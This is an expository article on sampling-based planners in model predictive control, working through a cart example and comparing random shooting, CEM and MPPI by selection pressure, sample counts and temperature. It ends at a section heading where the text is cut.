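# Sampling-Based Planners: Best-of-n Selection Inside a Control Loop

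## What a sampling-based planner does at each step

A sampling-based planner chooses a machine's actions while it runs, such as a car's steering or a robot arm's joint torques. At each step, it draws many candidate action sequences at random, predicts the result of each with a model, and scores them. It then executes the first action of the best sequence, or of an average over the good ones, measures the new state and starts over. Roboticists use these planners for driving, walking and handling objects. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns behavior from rewards, researchers use them with neural networks that have learned to predict how a system responds to actions.

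The control loop is older than the random sampling, and engineers call it model predictive control (MPC) or receding-horizon control. The second name refers to the fixed stretch the planner looks ahead (the horizon), which moves along with the machine. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the late 1960s and its first publication to 1978, and lists uses in chemical and nuclear plants, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. Controllers differ in the solver that finds the plan. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates solvers that follow derivatives of the cost from solvers that sample, and lists random shooting, the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) in the sampling group.

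Drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the best score is called best-of-n. The same method is used with language models, where people generate several answers and keep the one a scorer rates highest. A stronger search finds plans that look better in the planner's model, but whether the machine then does better depends on how well the score tracks the real result.

### One step with a cart

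For example, a 1 kg cart stands at position 0 on a straight track, and the planner has to stop it at the 1 m mark. An action is a one-second push, measured in newtons. The horizon covers two pushes, so a candidate is a pair of numbers.

The planner begins with an estimate of the current state: position 0, velocity 0. It then draws five candidates at random, each push from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 N. Next comes the rollout. For a cart without friction the model is elementary mechanics: after pushes a and b the cart is at 1.5a + 0.5b meters and moves at a + b meters per second. The scorer turns each predicted end state into a cost S, the squared distance from the mark plus the squared velocity, so that lower is better. Suppose the draw comes out like this:

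| Candidate | Pushes (N) | Final position (m) | Final velocity (m/s) | Cost S | MPPI weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| B | 1.4, −1.6 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| C | 1.2, −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| E | −0.2, 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.16 | 0.00 |

The perfect plan, 1 N forward and then 1 N back, is not among the five. From here, the methods differ in how they use the scores.

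Random shooting uses the best candidate unchanged, which here is A, so the cart receives a push of 0.8 N. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) paired this rule with a learned model, and researchers still choose it for its simplicity. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) uses it in its experiments because the model is then the planner's only learned part, so differences in performance point to differences in the model.

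CEM keeps a few of the best candidates, the elites, and averages them. With A and B as elites, the average plan is 1.1 N forward and 1.1 N back. CEM normally then draws a new batch around the average, with a spread fitted to the elites, and repeats this for several rounds before the controller acts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) replaced random shooting with CEM because the later batches lie closer to action sequences that have already scored well.

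MPPI uses all five. Each candidate gets a weight proportional to exp(−S/λ), where λ is the temperature, and the executed plan is the weighted average. The weights in the table belong to λ = 0.2 and give pushes of 1.02 and −0.89 N. (MPPI also corrects the weights when the planner samples around an earlier plan; around a plan of zero push the correction vanishes.)

So the same five rollouts lead to a first push of 0.8, 1.1 or 1.02 N. When simulated in the model, the CEM average has a cost of 0.01 and the MPPI average 0.02, compared with 0.05 for A. Averaging helps in this case because A falls short of the mark while still rolling forward and B overshoots while rolling back, so the two errors largely cancel. Errors don't always cancel this way. Lee (2026), in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the standard counterexample, in which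 two safe paths pass an obstacle on opposite sides and their average runs into it. Lee advises rolling out and checking the plan that the machine will execute, because the planner has not yet simulated the average.

Comparisons between the methods are hard to interpret. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Nagabandi, Konoglie et al., 2019) compared planners on a task in which a robot hand rotates two balls in its palm. Its MPPI-style planner clearly beat the alternatives, but that planner also smoothed the candidate actions over time, so the result does not isolate the effect of the weighted average.

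### Why the planner executes only the first action

Each plan for the cart includes a second push, which the planner does not carry out. Lee describes the later actions as predictions, not commitments. The planner may start its next search from them, but it still makes a new decision.

An example with a wrong model shows why the planner replans after every push. Suppose the real cart carries a load and weighs 1.25 kg, and the planner has chosen candidate A. After the first push of 0.8 N, the model predicts a position of 0.4 m and a velocity of 0.8 m/s, but the real cart is at 0.32 m and moves at 0.64 m/s. If the cart carried out the rest of plan A without a new measurement, it would finish at 0.72 m, still rolling. A planner that measures the state and searches again finds that, from 0.32 m and 0.64 m/s, the best plan in its model brakes with only 0.28 N and then 0.36 N. If the planner applies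 the first of these forces, measures, and replans once more, the cart is at 1.08 m after three seconds and has almost stopped, provided that each search finds the best plan in the model. The model still has the wrong mass, but the new measurements keep its errors from accumulating over the horizon. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) gives this justification for replanning at every step.

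Replanning cannot fix every problem. In one of Lee's examples, a cart approaches a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². It needs 0.25 m to stop, so if only 0.15 m of clearance remains, no amount of searching will prevent a collision. Replanning also doesn't help if the planner is shortsighted in the same way at every step. Lee gives the example of an unstable system whose state grows by a constant factor unless a control input pushes it back. If the planner looks one step ahead and its cost omits the next state, the input that minimizes the cost is always zero, so the state keeps growing however often the planner replans. The usual remedy is to add a terminal cost, a term that represents what happens after the horizon ends.

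Replanning does not remove a persistent bias in the model. Every new search ranks its candidates with the same model, so if the model overrates some kind of action, the planner is liable to keep picking it. Choosing a plan because the model or the scorer overrates it is called exploitation.

### Why sample instead of following gradients

A planner that has derivatives of the cost can repeatedly adjust a single plan in the direction that lowers the cost. This works well and takes little compute when the dynamics are smooth and the cost is simple. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, notes that on strongly nonlinear or nonconvex problems, gradient solvers depend heavily on the starting plan and may settle in a local minimum. Honda also notes that many of these solvers do not apply without extra smoothing if the cost or the dynamics have no derivative.

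Such cases are common in robotics. A simulator switches between contact and no contact when a foot touches the ground. A cost may jump when the robot enters an obstacle, or come from a lookup table. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) raced a one-fifth-scale vehicle around a dirt track and needed a hard, discontinuous penalty for leaving the track. A sampling planner can handle such a cost because it only needs the model to predict the outcome of a given sequence of actions.

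This planning method requires many model evaluations. Williams and colleagues calculate that 1,200 candidates of 2.5 seconds each, at 40 control steps per second, require about 4.8 million queries of the vehicle model every second. A graphics processor can handle this because the rollouts are independent and can run in parallel. The time steps within each rollout must run in order, so a longer horizon takes longer even on very parallel hardware. Simulators have also become fast. Howell and colleagues report that the physics engine MuJoCo simulates a humanoid with 27 degrees of freedom 4,000 times faster than real time on one processor thread.

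The same group built perhaps the plainest planner of this family. It keeps the current plan, adds noisy copies of it, rolls them all out and adopts the best. They meant it as a teaching baseline and found it "surprisingly competitive" with their gradient-based planners. They say this is partly because a planner inside a control loop only has to improve on its current plan, not converge, and can improve it again at the next step.

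Honda points out that the number of candidates random shooting needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, so with a fixed number of candidates, the chance of finding a near-optimal plan falls quickly as the dimension grows. Sampling also wastes computation on problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which can be solved directly. A method without derivatives still depends on a model, and Lee notes that "more samples do not correct model bias."

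### How far selection moves the planner

To compare settings, we need to measure how strongly a planner selects relative to its base distribution. This distribution, also called the proposal, is the one the planner draws candidates from before any selection. For the cart, it is the normal distribution centered on zero push. Williams and colleagues liken it to a Bayesian prior and usually set it to the system's behavior without control input. Honda describes it as the controller's default behavior.

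Selection makes some actions more common than they were under the base distribution. If the cart's first step were repeated many times, the executed pushes would cluster around 1 N, whereas pushes drawn from the base distribution cluster around zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this shift. For an action drawn from the new distribution, consider the logarithm of the ratio of its probability density under the new distribution to its density under the base distribution. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over many such actions. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

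For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by d, the average is d²/(2σ²). Moving the mean push from 0 to 1 N while keeping the standard deviation at 1 N therefore gives a divergence of half a nat, as Lee calculates for the same pair of distributions. A push drawn from the shifted distribution is typically about 1.6 times as likely under that distribution as under the base distribution. Moving the mean to 2 N gives 2 nats, so doubling the shift quadruples the divergence. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. A normal distribution with variance 4 has a divergence of 0.81 nat from one with variance 1, but the divergence in the other direction is 0.32 nat.

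Selection pressure is the divergence of what the planner executes from the base distribution. A planner that draws a single candidate and executes it exerts none. Drawing more candidates, keeping a smaller share of elites or lowering the temperature normally raises it. MPPI's objective includes this divergence explicitly, as a penalty weighted by λ and added to the expected cost. A planner that starts each search from its previous plan also shifts the distribution it samples from, so its behavior may drift far over many steps even when the pressure within each step is small.

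### Selection inside the model, control in the world

Selection pressure describes what happens among the candidates, not what happens to the cart. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, draws a distinction in his essay *Selection vs Control* that helps to separate the two. The essay starts from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to measure optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski objects that "space of possibilities" covers two different situations.

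In selection, a process can produce any option, get feedback on it, discard it and try another. Earlier attempts do not change how good later ones are, and only the final output counts. Simulated annealing, which improves a solution through repeated random changes, is an example. In control, the process takes only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, must turn sensor readings into fin movements as it flies, and each decision affects both the result and the options that remain.

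Selection and control therefore have to be measured differently. In selection, one can count the options and compare the output with a random draw, for example with a KL divergence from the base distribution. Any statement about how much a controller achieved needs assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, because the alternatives are paths that nobody took.

A sampling-based planner combines selection and control. Demski notes that a chess program has to play each game well, move by move, which is control, and that it does so by searching through a great many moves. He considers search inside the controller the best known way to build very powerful controllers. He adds that the search has to be judged by how well it picks high-value options within its model of the world, and the controller by how well it performs in the real environment. In the cart example, the search correctly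 chose plan A, which had the lowest predicted cost of the five plans, 0.05, but a loaded cart that followed the plan to the end would have incurred a cost of about 0.10. Anyone evaluating a planner should record both the predicted score of the chosen plan and the true return, meaning what the executed actions achieved in the real system or in a reference simulator.

Demski is less sure what kind of distinction he has drawn. He tries several definitions and finds a counterexample to each. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and many search algorithms use noisy evaluations, so perfect feedback does not separate selection from control. Evolution runs live, yet he counts it as selection, so selection cannot be defined as offline and control as online. He suspects that the terms describe ways of analyzing a system rather than types of system, so the same game-playing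 program could be viewed either way, and he says he is "still somewhat confused."

In sampling-based planners, selection and control seem better understood as kinds of analysis, because the two are nested more than once. Demski observes that a search that decides where to look next is itself in the position of a controller, since it cannot recover the computing time that each evaluation uses. He mentions estimation-of-distribution algorithms, a family that includes CEM, which build a model of where good options lie. CEM's candidates can fail in simulation without harm, but a batch drawn in the wrong place uses up part of the few milliseconds before the machine must act.

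## Choosing how many candidates to sample

The effect of increasing the number of candidates, n, depends on the planner. A planner that executes its best candidate, such as random shooting, selects more strongly as n grows. In MPPI, the temperature sets the selection strength, and extra candidates mainly make the weighted average less noisy. CEM shows both effects because it selects the best few of the n candidates as elites and then averages them.

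### How hard the best of n selects

A candidate's quantile F is the share of the base distribution that scores worse than it does. If ties have probability zero, a single random draw is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below some value f only if all n draws do, which happens with probability f^n. The derivative, n·f^(n−1), is the density of the winner's quantile, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The planner selects only by score, so among plans with the same score the winner still follows the base distribution. The density of the winning plan relative to the base distribution is therefore n·F^(n−1).

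The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners, which is ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln F. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), which studies choosing among language-model answers, proves that the same expression is an upper bound. Ties are one reason the true value can be lower. If the cost depends only on whether the cart reached its mark, many candidates share the best score and the planner in effect picks among them at random.

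For the five cart candidates, the formula gives a divergence of 0.81 nats over the pair of pushes. The planner executes only the first push, and ignoring the second cannot increase the divergence, so selection shifts the distribution of the executed action by at most 0.81 nats at this step.

With n = 256, there are three defensible figures for the strength of selection, and they differ by more than two bits:

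- **8 bits.** This is log2 n, the number of halvings that reduce 256 candidates to one. It is also the logarithm of the density ratio at the very top of the score range, where n·F^(n−1) reaches 256.
- **6.6 bits.** This is the KL divergence, 4.55 nats. It is smaller because most winners are a little below the top. A winner that beats 255/256 of the base distribution has a density ratio of only about 94.
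- **8.8 bits.** This is the expected number of optimization bits. For each winner, take the chance that one fresh draw scores at least as well, which is 1 − F, and then minus its base-2 logarithm. The average over winners is H_n/ln 2, where H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, here 6.12.

The harmonic number appears because −ln(1 − F) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 for a random draw, and the largest of n such values averages H_n. The average chance that a new draw matches or beats the winner is 1 in 257, or almost exactly 8 bits. The result exceeds 8 bits because the winner is occasionally a plan that only one draw in 10,000 would match or beat, which counts for 13.3 bits and pulls up the average.

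Optimization bits, Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, depend on the baseline distribution. Suppose scores are normally distributed and a planner samples around its previous plan, so that its candidates score on average three standard deviations better than candidates drawn around zero push. The median candidate is then worth 1 bit relative to its own batch's distribution and 9.5 bits relative to the distribution around zero push. Two bit counts therefore can't be compared unless their baselines are known.

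A planner may also log a different KL divergence, between the weights it gave to the n plans it drew and equal weights of 1/n. Random shooting puts all the weight on one plan, so this divergence is always ln n, or 5.55 nats for n = 256. It is larger than 4.55 nats because it treats the list of candidates as fixed. Over many repetitions the list and the winner both change, so the executed plans are more spread out than the weights on a single list. In the cart example, this divergence is 1.61 nats for choosing candidate A, compared with the 0.81 nats above, and 0.44 nats for the MPPI weights.

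### What more candidates gain with a perfect scorer

Bits depend only on rank, so they don't measure how much better the chosen plan is. That depends on the distribution of scores. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the scorer is always right. The last column is the best candidate's expected advantage over an average one, in standard deviations of the score.

| n | log2 n (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected optimization bits | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
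|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 2.51 |
| 256 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 2.83 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 3.24 |

Each doubling of n adds one nominal bit but improves the score by less than the doubling before it. Going from one candidate to two raises the average score by 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 500 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.20. Because the scores are normally distributed, raising the average by d standard deviations takes at least d²/2 nats of selection pressure, the same expression as for the cart's shifted push. The gain therefore grows at most with the square root of the selection pressure. Best-of-n comes close to this limit. At n = 100, the selection pressure is 3.6 nats, which allows a gain of at most 2.69 standard deviations, and best-of-100 achieves 2.51.

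Control costs usually have a lower bound, so the gain from sampling more candidates levels off sooner. In the cart's model, no plan can cost less than zero. The chance of drawing a plan that costs less than some small value c is about 0.18c, so the best of n candidates costs about 5.4/n on average. That is 0.05 for a hundred candidates and 0.005 for a thousand, a difference that is probably too small to matter on a real track.

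All this assumes that the best-scoring plan really is the best. When the scorer makes mistakes, a larger n also finds more of them.

### How many samples MPPI needs

MPPI's plan is an average of the candidates and usually matches none of them, so the expression n·F^(n−1) does not describe MPPI. The average estimates the mean of a fixed target distribution, which is the base distribution reweighted by exp(−S/λ). The temperature λ determines how far this target is from the base distribution, and n determines how accurate the estimate is.

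*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a language-model sampler that draws n answers and picks one at random with MPPI-style weights. As n grows, the distribution of picked answers approaches the reweighted distribution, and the remaining KL divergence shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. If the scores span a range of one unit, the paper's bound on this divergence is sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At λ = 0.2, about 370 samples are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nat, but at λ = 0.1 the same guarantee requires about 55,000. Once the divergence is small, more samples add almost no further selection toward high scores, whereas best-of-n keeps selecting more strongly as n grows.

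*Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (Lei, Nešić and Pu, 2026) bounds the distance between the plan MPPI produces from n samples and the plan it would produce from infinitely many. With probability 1 − δ, the distance is at most 4u·√(D/(nδ))·√(1 + χ²), where u is the largest input the machine allows and D is the number of values in a plan (inputs per step times steps). The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (r − 1)² over draws from the base distribution, where r is the ratio of the target density to the base density. It gives large ratios more weight than the KL divergence does.

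The bound makes it possible to translate selection pressure into a sample count. Suppose the target is a normal distribution with the same spread as the base distribution and a shifted mean. To keep the error constant, n must grow in proportion to 1 + χ²:

| Shift of the target (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Factor on n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 55 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,100 |

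The factor is the exponential of twice the KL divergence, so according to the bound, a low temperature or a badly placed base distribution quickly makes the required sample size impractical. *RRT Guided Model Predictive Path Integral Method* (2023) reached a related conclusion from older probability inequalities. Under its assumptions, the required sample size grows with the mean of the random control perturbation.

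Lei and colleagues also tested a simulated four-link robot arm that has to pass through a narrow gap. A plan consisted of four torques at each of five steps, so D was 20. They raised n from 500 to 50,000 at a fixed temperature of 7, repeated each setting 24 times, and used 400,000 samples to approximate infinite n. The errors in the plan and in its cost fell roughly as 1/√n, so the hundredfold increase in n cut them about tenfold. Sampling around a precomputed optimal plan gave smaller errors throughout than sampling around zero torque. With n fixed at 5,000, lower temperatures generally increased the errors.

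This sweep measures how well MPPI approximates its own ideal version, not how much better the arm moves, and at a high temperature the ideal version may be a mediocre plan. The error bound also applies only to a single planning step. A controller that runs at 50 steps per second and exceeds the bound on 1 percent of steps does so every two seconds on average. For this reason, Lei and colleagues prove only that, given a long enough horizon, a low enough temperature and enough samples, the controlled system very probably reaches a small region around the goal within a finite time. They do not claim that it stays there.

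### Why the number of plan dimensions matters

The best of 459 candidates has a 99 percent chance of being in the top 1 percent of the base distribution, regardless of the plan's dimension, but the dimension affects how good a plan in the top 1 percent is.

Near the best plan, a smooth cost rises with the squared distance from it, and the chance that a candidate lands within a given distance is proportional to that distance to the power D, where D is the number of values in a plan. Once n is large enough for the best candidate to land nearby, its excess cost therefore falls as n^(−2/D). The cart's plan has two pushes, so doubling n halves the excess cost. With 20 values in a plan, doubling n reduces the excess cost by only about 7 percent, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many candidates.

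Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, prove a similar result for MPPI. It allows costs with local minima and with jumps away from the optimum, provided that there is a single, clearly separated best plan. The number of samples that suffices is the product of three factors. The first is proportional to the number of iterations divided by the accepted failure probability. The second is exp(r²/(2σ²)), where r bounds the distance from the starting plan to the best plan and σ is the sampling spread, taken here as equal in all directions. When r = 3σ, this factor is about 90. The third has D/2 in its exponent and rises as the temperature falls. Since a more accurate plan needs a lower temperature, the sufficient n grows as the allowed error to the power −D. Halving the allowed error multiplies n by 4 for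 the cart (D = 2) and by about a million for the arm (D = 20).

This is compatible with the bound from Lei and colleagues, which contains only the square root of D, because Fiedler and Borghi's target is the best plan itself. Lei and colleagues hold the temperature fixed and compare with MPPI under infinitely many samples, so the difficulty of finding the best plan is hidden in the divergence term.

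For a linear system with a quadratic cost, D is the number of inputs times the horizon, so the sufficient n grows exponentially with the horizon. Fiedler and Borghi show only that this many samples are enough, and they expect sharper techniques to give a smaller n for narrower classes of problems. *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) also derives an exponential dependence on the horizon in a linear-quadratic setting, even when the planner samples around the best plan. An early action affects all later states, so a small error in it can add more to the total cost when the horizon is longer.

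In practice, planners use far fewer samples than these formulas suggest, partly because each search only has to improve on the current plan. Designers also make D smaller. In *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026) controlled a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints over a horizon of 26 steps. Choosing a separate value for every joint at every step would take 312 numbers per plan. They instead sampled six points per joint and drew a smooth curve through them, which reduced each plan to 72 numbers, and they used 1,024 candidates per round.

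*Sampling at Scale* (2026), by Jung, Georgiou and colleagues, compares two methods for moving simulated wheeled robots across a circular area with 11 obstacles without collisions. One sampled each robot's controls together with those of all its neighbors, so D grew with the number of neighbors. The paper's own method sampled only the robot's own controls, 400 numbers over the horizon, and handled the neighbors by exchanging planned paths. Both drew 4,096 candidates per update. With 12 robots, joint sampling covered 4,800 numbers, and the robots never all reached their goals without a significant collision. With 24 robots, it ran out of memory. The paper's own method still succeeded with 24 robots in 85 percent of runs when they had to swap places across the circle, and in at least 98 percent when they had random goals. The gap can't be attributed to sampling alone, because the methods also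 coordinate the robots differently. The plans were also computed once in advance, with a hundred rounds of coordination, which a control loop would not have time for.

### The compute budget

The number of model queries per second is the product of the number of candidates, the steps per rollout, the rounds of sampling and the control rate. The controller for the racing car of Williams and colleagues samples 1,200 candidates of 100 steps each, 40 times a second, which takes 4.8 million queries a second. The same number of queries would allow 600 candidates with twice the horizon, or 400 candidates in each of three rounds.

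Rounds cost time even on parallel hardware because each one has to wait for the scores of the last. Wang and colleagues report the trade-off for their four-legged robot, which had to trot at 1.5 meters per second:

| Planner | New rollouts per control step | Average speed (m/s) | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI, one round | 1,024 | 1.01 | 32 |
| DIAL-MPC, five rounds | 5,120 | 1.32 | 137 |
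| PPO-MPPI, reused rollouts | 1,024 | 1.29 | 33 |

DIAL-MPC, a variant of MPPI, uses five times as many rollouts but also narrows its sampling noise from round to round, so the extra rollouts alone don't explain its advantage. PPO-MPPI, the method of Wang and colleagues, takes 100 optimization steps on a single batch of candidates. As the sampling distribution moves, the planner reweights each candidate by how likely the new distribution is to produce it, relative to the old one. The old candidates become less representative as the distribution moves, so the method limits how much the optimizer can gain by moving far from the distribution that produced them. In a simulated quadrotor test, a version that reused candidates with a different limiting rule tracked a path with an average error of 8.5 centimeters, about the same as DIAL-MPC's 8.7 centimeters, in roughly a quarter of the time. Plain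 MPPI had an error of 12.9 centimeters.

Reuse also means that the number of rollouts no longer determines the selection pressure, because the planner can increase it by taking more optimization steps on the same 1,024 candidates.

The simulated robot in this test received a new command every 20 milliseconds, but even the fastest planner needed 32 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 5080. With these settings, the planner would have fallen behind on a real robot.

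### Spreading the candidates evenly

Random draws leave gaps and form clusters, especially when there are few of them. Low-discrepancy samples avoid this by covering the space as evenly as possible. An idealized case shows the possible benefit. Suppose the score increases with a single number, and the planner draws one candidate from each of 256 equally likely slices of the base distribution. The winner then always comes from the top slice, so its distribution has a KL divergence of 8 bits from the base distribution, compared with 6.6 bits for 256 independent draws.

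Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, tested deterministic samples on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and backing a truck with a trailer to a target. A plan has 30 numbers in both tasks. They computed sets of points in advance, spread to match a normal distribution as closely as possible, then shifted and stretched them to fit the planner's current distribution. Reusing the same points in every round makes the planner explore poorly, so one of their variants shuffles the dimensions each round.

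The experiments used 20 to 300 samples, with 100 random starting states for each setting. To isolate the effect of spreading the samples evenly, Walker and colleagues also built a version of their planner that differs only in drawing its samples at random. The evenly spread, deterministic samples gave slightly lower costs in almost all settings and smoother control signals. Smoothness matters because a motor that keeps switching direction wears out. Both versions took about the same computing time, roughly 167 milliseconds per control step on one processor core with 100 samples. Ordinary MPPI with a single round did clearly worse than all the planners with three rounds, but took only about a third of the time.

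Spacing the samples evenly takes little extra computation and improves results when the sample count is small, but it does not remove the problem of dimension. With 30 numbers in a plan, 300 points leave most of the space empty however well they are arranged.

### A procedure for choosing n

According to Honda, finding a general way to predict how many samples a planner needs is an open problem. The number depends on the temperature and on how steeply the cost changes, for example when many candidates hit an obstacle. It has to be found by measurement on the machine's own task.

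1. **Work out the ceiling.** Measure how many model steps per second the hardware delivers, then divide by the steps per rollout, the control rate and the number of rounds. A simulator that runs 5 million steps a second allows 2,000 candidates for a 50-step horizon at 50 Hz with one round. Keep a margin, perhaps half, for state estimation and slow moments.
2. **Reduce the dimension before adding candidates.** Sample a few points of a smooth curve instead of an independent value for every step, and leave out inputs that another controller can handle. If the ceiling is low, use evenly spread samples.
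3. **Sweep n offline.** Save a set of states from real or simulated runs, including difficult ones. Hold the base distribution and the temperature or elite fraction fixed, and plan from each state with n rising in steps of two or four, well beyond the ceiling. Repeat each setting with at least 20 random seeds. Record the predicted cost of the plan that the machine would execute and how much its first action varies between seeds. If that action still varies widely at the ceiling, the temperature is probably too low or the base distribution too far from good plans.
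4. **Compare true returns.** Run the whole control loop with every n that meets the deadline, and take the smallest one after which the true return no longer improves by more than the variation between seeds. If the predicted cost keeps falling while the true return gets worse, the model or the scorer is the likely problem, and a larger n will aggravate it.
5. **Watch the planner while it runs.** For MPPI, Honda recommends monitoring the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, and adjusting n as it changes. For the cart it is 2.8 out of five candidates. If it drops to one or two out of a thousand, the average rests on a couple of lucky draws, and the planner should use whatever time remains before the deadline to draw more.

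## Setting the temperature in MPPI

In MPPI, the temperature λ in the weights exp(−S/λ) mostly determines how strongly the planner selects. A low λ gives nearly all the weight to the best candidate, and a high λ averages all candidates almost equally. The weights come from a trade-off between cost and distance from the base distribution, so the same λ can produce weak selection in one state and strong selection in another.

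### Where the weights come from

Williams and colleagues choose a distribution over plans instead of a single plan. Let P be the base distribution and Q any other distribution. A good Q has a low expected cost but stays close to P, so they minimize

E_Q[S] + λ·KL(Q‖P),

where E_Q[S] is the average cost of plans drawn from Q. The temperature converts nats into units of cost. At λ = 2, moving one nat away from the base distribution pays off only if it lowers the expected cost by more than 2.

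The best Q, written Q*, multiplies the base density of each plan V by exp(−S(V)/λ) and divides by a constant Z, so that the probabilities add up to one. Z is the average of exp(−S/λ) over the base distribution. Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, give a short proof. Inserting the formula for Q* into KL(Q‖Q*) and rearranging gives

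E_Q[S] + λ·KL(Q‖P) = −λ ln Z + λ·KL(Q‖Q*).

On the right, Q appears only in the last term, which is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise. Q* therefore gives the lowest value, −λ ln Z, which is the free energy.

The machine needs one plan, but Q* is a distribution that can have any shape. Williams and colleagues therefore approximate Q* with a normal distribution that has a fixed spread Σ and a free center U, and choose U to minimize KL(Q*‖N(U, Σ)). The only term that depends on U is the average squared distance between U and plans drawn from Q*. The mean of Q* minimizes that term, so MPPI returns the mean. Minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(N(U, Σ)‖Q*), would be a nonconvex problem and would lead to gradient steps whose size is hard to tune while a machine is running.

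The last step is to estimate the mean from samples. If the planner draws its candidates from P, it weights each by exp(−S/λ), divides by the sum of the weights and averages. A running controller usually samples around its previous plan Û instead, so more candidates fall near Û than if they were drawn from P. The planner corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the ratio of the base density to the sampling density. When P centers on zero push, this has the same effect as adding λ·Û·Σ⁻¹·V to the cost. For a cart whose previous plan was 1 N forward and 1 N back, with a spread of 1 N and λ = 0.2, the extra cost of pushes a and b is 0.2(a − b), which penalizes candidates that push harder in the same pattern.

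Some implementations omit this correction. *Risk-Constrained MPPI Tuning with Update-Aware MA-ES Racing* (2026) points out that the update then has a different target. It also notes that taking the mean projects one distribution onto another, which does not guarantee that the resulting plan solves the control problem.

### What λ does to the cart

The cart has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, so there is an exact formula for the plan that MPPI would produce with infinitely many candidates. The base distribution is again normal, centered on zero push with a spread of 1 N, and the best plan is to push 1 N forward and then 1 N back.

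| λ | Ideal MPPI plan (N) | Predicted cost | KL of Q* from the base (nats) | Effective sample size (share of n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38, −0.08 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 0.79, −0.65 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 8% |
| 0.02 | 0.97, −0.95 | 0.0007 | 4.6 | 0.8% |

Even with unlimited candidates, MPPI stops short of the best plan, because the KL term penalizes pushes away from zero. In this example the ideal plan is exactly the one that minimizes S plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared pushes. At λ = 0.2, MPPI behaves as if each squared newton cost 0.1. (The five candidates in the earlier example gave pushes of 1.02 and −0.89 N at this temperature, which shows how inaccurate an average of five can be.)

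λ determines both how sharply the weights favor good candidates and how heavily the planner penalizes control effort. Williams and colleagues separate the two by moving the center of the base distribution to α times the current plan, with α between 0 and 1. The effort penalty is then scaled by λ(1 − α). With α = 0, the base distribution pulls the plan toward zero control input. With α = 1, it pulls toward the previous plan, which makes the motion smoother. Values in between balance low effort against smoothness.

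### Five candidates at three temperatures

Suppose the planner draws five candidates from the base distribution, and their costs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The KL divergence in this table compares their weights with equal weights of 1/5.

| λ | Weights | KL (nats) | Effective sample size | Weighted average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 | 0.01 | 4.9 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.64, 0.23, 0.09, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.61 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
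| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.61 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

At λ = 10, the planner weights the candidates almost equally. At λ = 0.1, it becomes random shooting, and the divergence reaches its maximum for five candidates, ln 5.

Williams and colleagues and Walker and colleagues call λ the "inverse temperature", but it acts as a temperature. A high λ spreads weight over many candidates, just as a high temperature in physics spreads probability over many states. Williams and colleagues warn that raising the temperature too far gives most candidates a weight of zero, but this happens when λ is lowered. Anyone who copies a setting from a paper should check whether the weights are exp(−S/λ) or exp(−λS).

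Implementations also subtract the lowest sampled cost from every cost before they compute the weights. This leaves the weights unchanged because it multiplies each exponential by the same factor. Without the subtraction, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds exp(−S/λ) to zero once S/λ exceeds roughly 100. If this happens for every candidate, the planner divides zero by zero when it normalizes the weights.

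### A price on KL and a cap on KL

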